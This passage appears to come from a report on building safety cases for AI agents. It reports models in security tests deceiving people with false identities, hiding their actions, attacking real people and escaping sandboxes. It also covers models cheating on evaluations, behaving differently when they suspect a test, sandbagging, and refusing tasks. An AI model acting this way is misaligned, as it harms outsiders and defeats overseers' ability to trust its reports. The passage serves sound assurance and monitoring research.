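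Attackers choose inputs that they expect to succeed, rather than following a profile. An attacker who learns that the detector is weak on long chains will send only long chains, and the detector's failure rate will then be 4%. An attacker who has found a message that always gets through can send it every time. Defences that researchers reported as robust have repeatedly failed when testers later adapted their attacks to them.

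The best available check is to keep whole families of attacks away from the people who build the defence and use them only in the final test. Kaur wants developers to report the gap in attack success rates between known and held-out families next to the main result. If known attacks succeed 1% of the time and held-out ones 20%, the defence has mostly learned to recognise familiar attacks, and developers should not report the 1% on its own in the safety case. Once they have used the held-out attacks to improve the defence, they need new ones.

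The safety case also has to state the link between test and use as a claim that a reviewer can challenge. For ordinary users, this claim could be a value of c, supported by logs. For attacks, *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) suggests a GSN case in which each known attack appears as a counterclaim. A database records each attack's success rate, the AI model attacked and the conditions under which the attack works, so that engineers can see which goals a new result affects. The paper describes work in progress and tests the idea only on small examples.

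Such a database can keep a safety case up to date with reported attacks. Neither the database nor a held-out test gives the probability that someone will invent a better attack next month, so developers who expect determined attackers have good reason to limit what the agent can do if the detector fails.

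## Do test transcripts show how the agent behaves in use?

Even if testers give the e-mail agent exactly the messages it will receive in use, the transcripts may show little about how it will behave there. The log may be incomplete, reviewers may misread it, or the agent may behave differently in response to signs that it is being tested. An incomplete or misread log is less reliable evidence of what the agent did in the test. A change in behaviour weakens the inference from the test to use, even if the log is complete and reviewers read it correctly.

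### Gaps in the record

In July 2026, a network alarm alerted the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, to a serious failure in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some against real people. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

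In the worst run, Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to vouch for it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A blog post by Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, which included a plan to delay a supportive comment from a second false account so that the comment would look independent.

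The edits were to public posts, and AISI saw no attack on its own systems, so investigators could use the transcripts to work out what had happened. Someone who looked only at the project's web page afterwards might have been misled. A safety case should therefore rely on a log that the agent cannot change. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, recommends treating an agent's transcripts as untrusted input and the software that records them as critical to security. Rein also notes that current AI systems still seem bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers.

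Even a perfect log of messages and tool calls leaves out any reasoning the model did not write down. According to a Chinese news report on later AISI tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. The absence of a written plan to leak a file is therefore becoming weaker evidence that the model had no such plan.

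Investigators can also overlook whole transcripts. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and those runs contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. AISI also reviewed its old tests and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

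### What a pass rate leaves out

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* says evaluators should read transcripts as well as count successes, because a pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why. In 2025 AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine AI models, which each tried 71 hacking exercises ten times. Staff read a sample of failed runs, measured features such as transcript length and the number of tool calls, and searched for particular phrases. They also had another language model label individual messages.

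Many failures had little to do with ability. AISI reports that one model refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It often refused through the answer-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Three other models often stopped calling tools and instead declared the task impossible or gave the user instructions. Badly formed tool calls, which might have pointed to a software fault, were negligibly rare.

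Suppose the model that kept refusing had succeeded in 142 of its 710 attempts and refused in 213. Its pass rate would be 20%, or 29% with the refusals left out. If it could have solved every task it refused, the rate would be 50%. A developer who argues that a model is too weak to do harm has to allow for the highest of these figures or find a way to get the model to attempt the tasks it refused.

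The e-mail agent passes a red-team test if it declines to send a tax return because the request looks fraudulent. But if it stops calling tools because of a fault in the test software, the session didn't test the agent. If 100 of the 520 clean sessions on version 2 ended because of such a fault, only 420 tests remain, and the upper bound on the leak rate rises from 0.57% to 0.71%.

### Errors by automated readers

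In the 2025 study AISI took the labels from its language model as accurate. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* sets out a stricter procedure:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Collect the transcripts in a structured database.
3. Read some of them by hand.
4. Turn the broad question into signals that someone could locate in a transcript.
5. Build a scanner, a program that looks for those signals.
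6. Compare a subset of the scanner's results with the right answers, using several human judges where the question is subjective.
7. Use the results to fix the test or for further analysis.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the paper this procedure comes from. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says CAISI drew partly on its experience finding and fixing cheating in its own evaluations.

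The choice of subset in the sixth step affects which of the scanner's errors reviewers can find. Suppose 10 of 10,000 e-mail transcripts contain a leak, and a scanner catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers who check only the 109 or so flagged transcripts will learn that most of the flags are false alarms, but they won't see the leak the scanner missed. To estimate how many leaks it misses, they need to test it on transcripts with known leaks, which serve as a positive control. Even if the scanner catches all the leaks in a set of 30, its true miss rate could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

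AISI ran this kind of check on a monitor that looks for cheating, which AISI defines as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. It tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified. People probably find the obvious examples first, so the estimated miss rate may be too low, and AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time. In one run, where a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems.

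Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is a poor substitute for a monitor. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they called it wrong in less than half of cases. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

How cheating affects a safety case depends on the claim. If a model gets the answer to a hacking exercise from the internet, its score overstates its ability, which makes a claim of inability harder to support than it should be. If an agent cheats on a test of its safety, the developers may record a pass that it did not earn. An attempt to cheat also refutes any claim that the agent stays within its instructions.

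Monitors that read only an agent's actions can miss a lot too. In another AISI experiment, researchers told models to try to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the figure for all runs is about 16%. The 45% figure is also useful because it indicates what the model could do if someone overcame its refusals.

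Checking what the agent did is safer than relying on its account. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tester describes first suspecting a fault in the grading program, because it had marked runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating and the model's explanations seemed honest. But the numbers in the model's code differed from those in its explanations. For the e-mail agent, the corresponding check is to compare the transcript with the mail server's copy of each outgoing message and with the final list of approved addresses.

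### Why the agent acted

An agent's written reasoning can mislead reviewers who want to know why a failure happened, as Anthropic's four incidents show. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise with instructions that falsely stated it had no internet access. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. Throughout, the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

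In July 2026 Anthropic largely accepted these statements and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It withdrew that reading in September after a series of experiments. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original tool calls one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% of them as real.

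Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the package, after adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it carried on outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. Adding an explicit line that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

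The model's stated belief therefore explains much less of its behaviour than it appears to in the transcript. The reruns also have weaknesses, because they began partway through a long run and another AI model graded the results. But a safety case can avoid most of the difficulty by citing the agent's actions as evidence and treating its stated reasons as a hypothesis. Automated monitors should also treat stated reasons with caution. Anthropic found that its monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed this incident, because they accepted its claim that nothing was real.

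Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found a similar gap when they reran AISI's worst case with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to indicate that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that an attack would harm a real person, yet it continued the attack in every rerun, so asking an agent what it would do cannot replace observing it. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

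### What the incidents refute

AISI's transcripts refute the claim that Mythos 5, as AISI had set it up, never acts against people outside its task. Later doubts about what the model believed don't change this, because its actions reached real people.

How often such behavior would occur in use is still unknown. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some prompts also wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI adds that it had switched off filters that ordinary users would encounter and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people.

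The clean runs are even weaker evidence. The five other models took no unauthorised actions in 44 runs, about nine per model, but nine clean runs are compatible with a rate of unauthorised actions as high as 28%.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the behaviour was more general by running eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what reason it gave when it did not.

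| AI model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
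| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

A safety case that cited only the attack rates would treat GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 the same, since both rates were zero. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack when that looks easier. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons for holding back, but it also showed more awareness than older models that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, and newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

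### When the agent suspects a test

Test awareness is becoming common. In one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) says that several properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

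An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the agent does. The tester in peralice's post tried to measure this by taking a task that tempts models to cheat and adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the added sentence, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53% instead of 57%. The post calls these results tentative, and they come from a single task.

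The effect on a null result depends on two quantities. Let a be the share of sessions in which the agent suspects a test, and let k be the factor by which suspicion multiplies its leak rate. If the agent leaks at rate p when it suspects nothing, testers will see leaks at the rate

p(1 − a + ak)

To get an upper bound on p, they have to divide the usual bound by the expression in brackets. The table shows the results for 520 clean sessions with the e-mail agent, using AISI's 96% for a and the two values of k from peralice's experiment. The results are only illustrative, because the values of a and k come from other tasks and considering a possibility is weaker than believing it.

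| Effect of suspicion on the leak rate | Number of unsuspecting sessions with the same weight | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 1) | 520 | 0.57% |
| As for Fable 5.1 (k = 0.93) | 485 | 0.62% |
| As for Fable 5.2 (k = 0.21) | 124 | 2.4% |
| Stops all leaks (k = 0) | 21 | 14% |

A leak seen in a test is no weaker as evidence if the agent suspected it was being tested. If suspicion makes the agent more careful, it will probably leak more often in use than it did in the test.

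The exception is an agent that believes its surroundings are simulated and becomes more reckless, which makes k greater than 1. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs in the hacking exercises that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overestimate the rate on real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such failures as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had attacked real people while calling them simulated.

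An agent can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, as Fable 5.1 illustrates. Some models also say during real use that they suspect they are in a simulation. An agent that suspects a test equally often in tests and in real use, and reacts in the same way, would leak at the same rate in both, so a count of suspicious remarks is not enough to dismiss a null result. A lack of such remarks is not enough to trust one either. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both whether models tend to distinguish tests from real use and whether they can.

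A related defeater is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. It threatens inability arguments such as DeepMind's. AISI's position at the end of 2025, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), was that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but there was no evidence that they did so spontaneously. AISI also published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging in December 2025.

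Experiments can narrow the dispute over whether agents behave the same way in tests as in use. Developers can tell the agent that it is in a test, as peralice did, or add evidence that its surroundings are real, as Anthropic did, and see whether its actions change. They can also compare how it behaves on obvious traps and on ordinary work. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on tasks built to tempt it, but on other measures it seemed to lie and exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did. If those results are right, the tempting tasks made Fable 5.2 look better than it was.

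The most direct experiment for the e-mail agent would be to put attack messages in the mailboxes of consenting trial users and hold the agent's replies until someone has checked them. The attacks would arrive among real mail, with few signs of a test. If 520 of them produced no leaks, and the agent expressed no more suspicion of them than of the other mail, a reviewer could reasonably use the 0.57% bound for attacks of that kind without correcting it for test awareness.

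## Can different kinds of evidence be combined into one claim?

If the trial in real mailboxes goes well, the e-mail agent's developers will have 520 clean transcripts, a model checker's report on the guard and a folder of adversarial examples. They would like the combined evidence to make a stronger case than any one item. Whether it does depends on whether a single mistake could undermine several kinds of evidence at once, and whether all the evidence concerns the same claim about the same system.

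### What a second line of evidence adds

Nuclear engineers have long argued from more than one kind of evidence. The safety case for the Sizewell B power station used a two-legged argument for its protection software. One leg relied on how the developers had built the software, and the other on analysis and tests of the finished product.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out what a second leg can add. Let α be the doubt that remains about the claim when a leg's assumptions are true, and p the probability that they are false. If false assumptions make a leg worthless, the doubt with one leg is at most

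α(1 − p) + p

With both values at 10%, the doubt is 19% and confidence in the claim is 81%. More tests of the same kind would reduce α but leave p unchanged. Now add another leg with the same α and p, and let r be the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. The doubt is then at most

α(1 − r) + r

If the two sets fail independently, r is 1% and confidence rises to 89.1%. If r is 5%, confidence is 85.5%. If they always fail together, r is 10% and confidence stays at 81%, so the extra leg has added nothing. (Bloomfield and Littlewood derive the formula for a special case that these numbers do not fit, but it also follows from the cautious assumption that two sound legs are worth no more than one.)

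Combining legs of different kinds can give more confidence. Suppose a proof makes the claim certain if the specification is right, and there is a 10% chance that the specification is wrong. If we add the testing leg, which gives 81% confidence, the claim is in doubt only if the specification is wrong and the testing leg also misleads. If these are independent, the doubt is 0.1 × 0.19, or 1.9%, and confidence is 98.1%.

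Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that such independence is realistic. Engineers who learn that their tests did not represent real use have reason to wonder whether they also misunderstood the requirements when writing the specification. Even physicists, who have a tradition of repeating one another's experiments, were overconfident for more than a century about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light.

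The legs also depend on each other's results. A single failure in testing refutes a proof that the software has no faults of that kind, and the testing leg then has to support the claim alone. The testing may still be enough if it is long enough. Supporting a claim of less than one failure per thousand demands at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands if there are no failures, or 6,635 failure-free demands if there is also one failure.

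### When a favourable result lowers confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models the link between a proof and a set of tests in more detail. The proof depends on the specification, and the tests depend on an oracle, which decides whether each output is right. Someone who misunderstands the requirement may get both the specification and the oracle wrong.

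In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the separate doubts would give 1.4%, so treating the legs as independent would understate the remaining doubt by a factor of about three.

In other examples, adding a successful proof to clean tests lowers confidence in the claim. Suppose an expert is 80% confident that the specification is right. The model cautiously assumes that any system would pass verification against a wrong specification. In one example, only half would pass against a right one, so a pass lowers confidence in the specification from 80% to 67%. If a wrong specification usually means a wrong test oracle, the clean tests also become weaker evidence. The effect depends partly on the cautious assumption, and Littlewood and Wright leave open whether real experts' beliefs would ever produce it.

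The e-mail agent could easily have this kind of mistake. If the scoring program also treats "trusted" as "on the approved list", as the specification wrongly does, it will miss the false accountant's leak just as the model checker does. The developers would then have two clean reports based on the same wrong definition.

Calculating confidence in a combined claim still requires someone to judge whether the sources of evidence are independent. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) attaches a degree of belief and a degree of uncertainty to each element of a GSN diagram. Under its usual settings, eight favourable results and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.8. Two such sources combine to give 0.89 if they are independent, but if they are dependent, the method averages them and the belief stays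 at 0.8. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is often not independent, for example when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. Different pieces of evidence about a single agent nearly always involve the same AI model.

### Contracts and a ledger

The theory of legs works best when every leg supports the same claim, but different pieces of evidence about AI agents rarely do. For example, a proof may cover every run of the guard, while a test report covers 520 sessions of the whole deployment. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) therefore gives each requirement a contract that states what kind of evidence the requirement needs.

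| Contract | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Exact | The requirement holds in every run of the deployment, under stated assumptions |
| Suite | In a named set of test runs, the requirement applied at least a stated number of times and the agent never broke it |
| Risk | The chance of a breach is at most a stated value, at a stated confidence, for a named distribution of runs |

A ledger then lists each requirement with its deployment, contract and status. A requirement is *established* if the evidence meets its contract. It is *addressed but not established* if the developers have a method that could settle it but the evidence falls short, perhaps because they found a breach, tested too few cases or left an assumption unsupported. It is *unaddressed* if none of their methods could settle it. A method that nobody has run gets a different entry from one that was run and found nothing.

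Whether a method could settle a requirement depends on what its record contains. Suppose the user approves an address in one run, and the agent adds the same address unprompted in another. If each log contains only "address added to list", any program that reads only the logs must give both runs the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. Huang proves more generally that a checker can always be right only if runs with the same record either all meet the requirement or all fail it. A better program would not help here unless the log also recorded who made the change.

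### What five methods found in 456 runs

Huang tried the ledger on published runs from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer support. The runs covered 114 telecom tasks, each attempted four times by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, with another AI model playing the customer. Huang added one method at a time and counted the runs that at least one method flagged.

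| Method added | What it examines | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scoring | Whether the task ended as it should | 231 |
| Rule checker | The complete log, against 19 rules from the company's policy | 391 |
| Support check | Whether what the agent had read justified certain actions and claims | 401 |
| Warning monitor | Early signs of failure, learned from the benchmark's scores | 407 |
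| Gate | Each attempt to restore a phone line, before it happens | 407 |

The support check found failures that no rule covered. In one run, the agent checked the price and the customer's data usage, as the rules required. It read that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and told them that plenty was left, but still sold them a top-up for $2.

The warning monitor agreed with the benchmark's scoring on 161 failed runs, when about 93 would be expected if the two were unrelated. Huang had trained the monitor on the benchmark's scores, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. The monitor also had the same gaps as the scores. It caught none of the 30 breaches of the rule about ended contracts, while a version trained on that rule caught 22.

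Four of the rules apply only when the customer's phone has a particular fault, which the rule checker looked up in benchmark data that the agent never saw. Those four rules account for 307 of the 540 breaches, so many of the flagged runs may contain mistakes that the agent had no way to recognise. The study also used simple stand-ins for more advanced methods and an old AI model, so it is better evidence about how to combine results than about how often agents fail today.

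No method flagged the remaining 49 runs. Huang does not count them as compliant, because they could contain a failure that none of the methods checks for. For example, the study left a twentieth rule out of the flagged totals, a formatting rule against putting prose and a tool call in the same message. The agent broke this rule in 452 of the 456 runs, including at least 45 of the 49. That breach is trivial, but a serious failure that nobody had written a rule against would also have gone unflagged.

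### A guarantee for the deployment with a gate

Under the rule about ended contracts, the agent must not restore a line once a record has shown it that the line's contract is over. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes. In one of those 22, the agent looked up a suspended line, read that the contract had ended on 31 January 2025, restored the line after the customer paid an overdue bill, and then passed the customer to a human, which was the only step the benchmark required.

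A gate can enforce this rule by refusing to restore any line for which the agent has already seen an ended contract. Huang replayed the 30 forbidden calls through such a gate, and it refused them all. With the gate in place, the rule holds in every run, provided that every restore call goes through the gate and the gate keeps the full history. The ledger therefore lists the rule twice, as established exactly for the deployment with the gate and as unmet for the deployment without it.

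The guarantee comes from the gate, not the agent's behaviour, so it does not carry over to the agent alone. Without the gate, the same agent breaks the rule almost every time the rule applies. A safety case that cited the guarantee for "the agent" would be false for any customer who deployed the agent without the gate.

Results from tests without the gate do not transfer to the agent with the gate either. Without the gate, the agent kept to the limit of 2 gigabytes per top-up in all 181 runs in which it sold one. With the gate, it would sometimes be refused and have to do something else, and nobody has recorded what it would do. Gates can change the rest of a run considerably. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared two kinds of gate on seven AI models. A gate that blocked a forbidden step and gave a warning, but let the agent insist, improved compliance for five of them. A gate that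 ended the run after repeated breaches was the worst setting for four, because the agents had no chance to recover.

The gate's guarantee also covers only what the agent has seen in the records, so a line whose record is out of date would still get through. Huang lists the rule about the true state of the contract as unaddressed, since none of the methods has access to that state. A gate also cannot enforce a rule such as "run a diagnostic after every repair", because it can only refuse actions, not make them happen. Elkoussy and Perez leave rules of this kind to a checker that reads the whole log after the run has ended.

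### Adding up the risks

When several requirements have risk bounds for the same deployment and the same distribution of runs, the bounds can be added. If the chance of breaking requirement j is at most εⱼ, with confidence 1 − δⱼ, then

chance of breaking any of them ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₘ

with confidence of at least 1 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₘ). Like the cautious method of subtracting doubts, this does not require independence.

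Suppose testers score 520 attack sessions on the e-mail agent for leaks in message text and find none. Someone then thinks of calendar invitations, so the testers score another 300 sessions, chosen in the same way, for leaks by that route alone and again find none. The 95% upper bounds on the chance of a leak are 0.57% for message text and 0.99% for calendar invitations. A proof that attachments cannot leak adds zero to the total if its assumptions hold. The chance of a leak by any of the three routes is therefore at most about 1.57%, but with only 90% confidence, because the two 5% chances of error also add up. For 95% confidence overall, each bound needs 97.5% confidence, which raises the total to 1.93%.

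As before, adding the bounds overstates the risk. If the testers had scored all 820 sessions for both routes and found no leaks, they could have put the chance of either leak below 0.37%. Keeping complete records is therefore worthwhile, because someone can score them again when a new route is discovered.

Simpler rules for combining results can fail. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes an automated system that merges results from red teaming, robustness tests and proofs as developers assemble a product. In its example, one AI model withstands 80% of attacks and another 60%, and a "conservative" rule gives the pair the lower score, 60%. But the two may fail on different attacks. If the pair answers correctly only when both models do, their failure rates of 20% and 40% could add up, and the pair would withstand only 40% of attacks.

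Some results cannot be included in the sum. A suite result is evidence about other runs only with an argument that they are similar, and the gate's zero applies only to the deployment with the gate. A low failure rate on the benchmark's own scoring does not bound the rate of rule-breaking, since an agent could complete every task and break a rule each time. Huang shows that developers also need to bound the chance that a run breaks a rule and still passes the benchmark.

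### Why 114 tasks set the bound

The agent never broke the rule against making more than one tool call per message, which applied in all 456 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of breaches would be 0.66%. But each task appears four times, with the same customer, fault and instructions, so the attempts are related in the same way as reworded prompts. At the extreme, where all four attempts always agree, they provide no more information than one. Huang therefore counts tasks:

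1 − 0.05^(1/114) ≈ 2.6%

This figure holds however closely the four attempts are related, and it is four times the optimistic figure. It assumes that the 114 tasks are a fair sample of the work the agent will do. Nobody has shown this for real customers, so the ledger does not count the figure as a bound on the risk in use. The figure also covers only compliance with the wording of one rule. The agent also never broke the rule that it must check usage before selling a top-up, and the run with the needless $2 charge complied with that rule.

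### What the log has to contain

Incomplete records limit what developers can check in old transcripts. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from existing benchmarks through a monitor, a program that compares the events in a run with rules in temporal logic. Five general rules required approval before a risky action, such as deleting a file or sending data out. This experiment, on GPT-4o's runs in AgentDojo, produced the 29.3% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier in connection with guards.

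The cause was mostly missing information in the records. None of the 6,899 runs contains an approval, because in AgentDojo the user writes one message and then leaves the agent to work. In τ-bench, an earlier benchmark whose policy tells agents to ask first, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain the user's permission before the agent changes anything. Without approvals in the AgentDojo runs, the rules flagged every action of a risky type, which a keyword list could have done. None of the three sets of attack records that the researchers examined had real timestamps, so no monitor could use them to check a rule such as "the user consented within the last 24 hours".

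One of their rules, which is close to the e-mail agent's, flags a message only if the recipient's address has not already appeared in a contact, sender or participant field. On GPT-4o's office tasks, flagging every outgoing message or file produced false alarms in 15.2% of harmless runs and detected 42.5% of successful attacks. The narrower rule reduced these figures to 10.9% and 39.2%. The drop in false alarms was two runs out of 46, but across 1,376 harmless runs by many AI models, the narrower rule removed 37 false alarms and added none.

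Kekatos and colleagues then attacked the record by inserting one line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker's address, and 99% of the 203 runs the rule had flagged now passed. A stricter version accepts an address only if it came back from a lookup the agent had made, and no planted line got past it. Both versions gave the same verdicts on the unaltered records, so a test without an attacker could not have shown which was safe. An attacker who controls the address book itself could still defeat the stricter rule.

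They propose that logs record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the data source, an identifier for any approval, and the state before and after. For the e-mail agent, the approval matters most. The user's approval of an address has to be logged where the agent cannot write. Otherwise, neither the guard nor the testers can tell the user's accountant from the false one.

### The e-mail agent's evidence in one argument

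The developers of version 2 can now put their evidence together. Suppose the guard stops any message with a private file attached unless the user has approved every recipient, and a detector screens the text of messages to everyone else. The evidence is as follows:

- The model checker found no breach in any of the six reachable states, and the trace that broke version 1 no longer works.
- A search program found 12 altered messages that make the AI model copy private text into a reply. The testers sent each one to the full deployment 50 times, and the detector stopped every leak.
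- Testers put 520 attack messages into the mailboxes of consenting trial users. People checked every outgoing message and found no leak by any route.

In GSN, the argument might look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | Fewer than 0.58% of attacks like those in the trial make version 2 send private data to an unapproved recipient (95% confidence), and no attack makes it do so by attaching a private file |
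| Context | Versions of the AI model, guard and detector; permissions; how testers chose the attacks; "approved" means approved by the user, as recorded where the agent cannot write |
| Strategy | Prove what the guard can enforce and measure the rest |
| Goal A (exact) | No message leaves with a private file attached unless the user has approved every recipient |
| Solutions for A | Model checker's report; comparison of the formal model with the code; replay of the old trace |
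| Goal B (risk) | Fewer than 0.58% of attacks like those in the trial cause a leak by any route (95% confidence) |
| Solution for B | The 520 transcripts, compared with the mail server's copies |
| Goal C (suite) | None of the 12 known adversarial examples causes a leak in version 2 |
| Solution for C | Report on the 600 repeat tests |
| Assumptions | Every outgoing message passes through the guard; the trial attacks were independent; the agent behaves the same way outside the trial |

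This top goal is the strongest claim that the evidence supports, but it is much weaker than "never leaks". The proof does not lower the 0.58%, because the trial already counted leaks by attachment. It adds protection against untried attacks. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish subclaims that cover different circumstances from those that cover the same circumstances in different ways, and the second kind can raise confidence. The proof and the trial both cover attachments, so the argument has two legs for attachments. For message text, it has only the trial and the 12 examples.

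The adversarial examples contribute no number, since 600 repeats of 12 messages provide little evidence about a thirteenth message. They are more useful as a positive control. If the testers switch the detector off and resend the 12 messages in a closed test, the people who check outgoing mail should report a leak whenever the AI model copies private text. If they miss any of these leaks, the bound in Goal B is too low.

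Several doubts remain open, and the developers should attach each one to the element it threatens:

- **Goal A:** The mail program may resend a stopped message without calling the guard, or replace an approved group address with members whom the user never approved. The proof covers neither, because the formal model leaves both out.
- **Goal B:** Attackers may invent something unlike the trial attacks. The agent may also have recognised some of the trial attacks as tests.
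- **Context:** A confidential letter in a folder that the user has not labelled private is outside the whole argument.
- **No element at all:** Nothing here shows that the agent still gets its ordinary work done.

If the developers replace the AI model, Goal A still holds, because the proof assumed the agent could attempt any action. Goals B and C apply only to the old deployment, so the testers have to rerun the trial and the 12 examples before anyone can cite the 0.58% figure.
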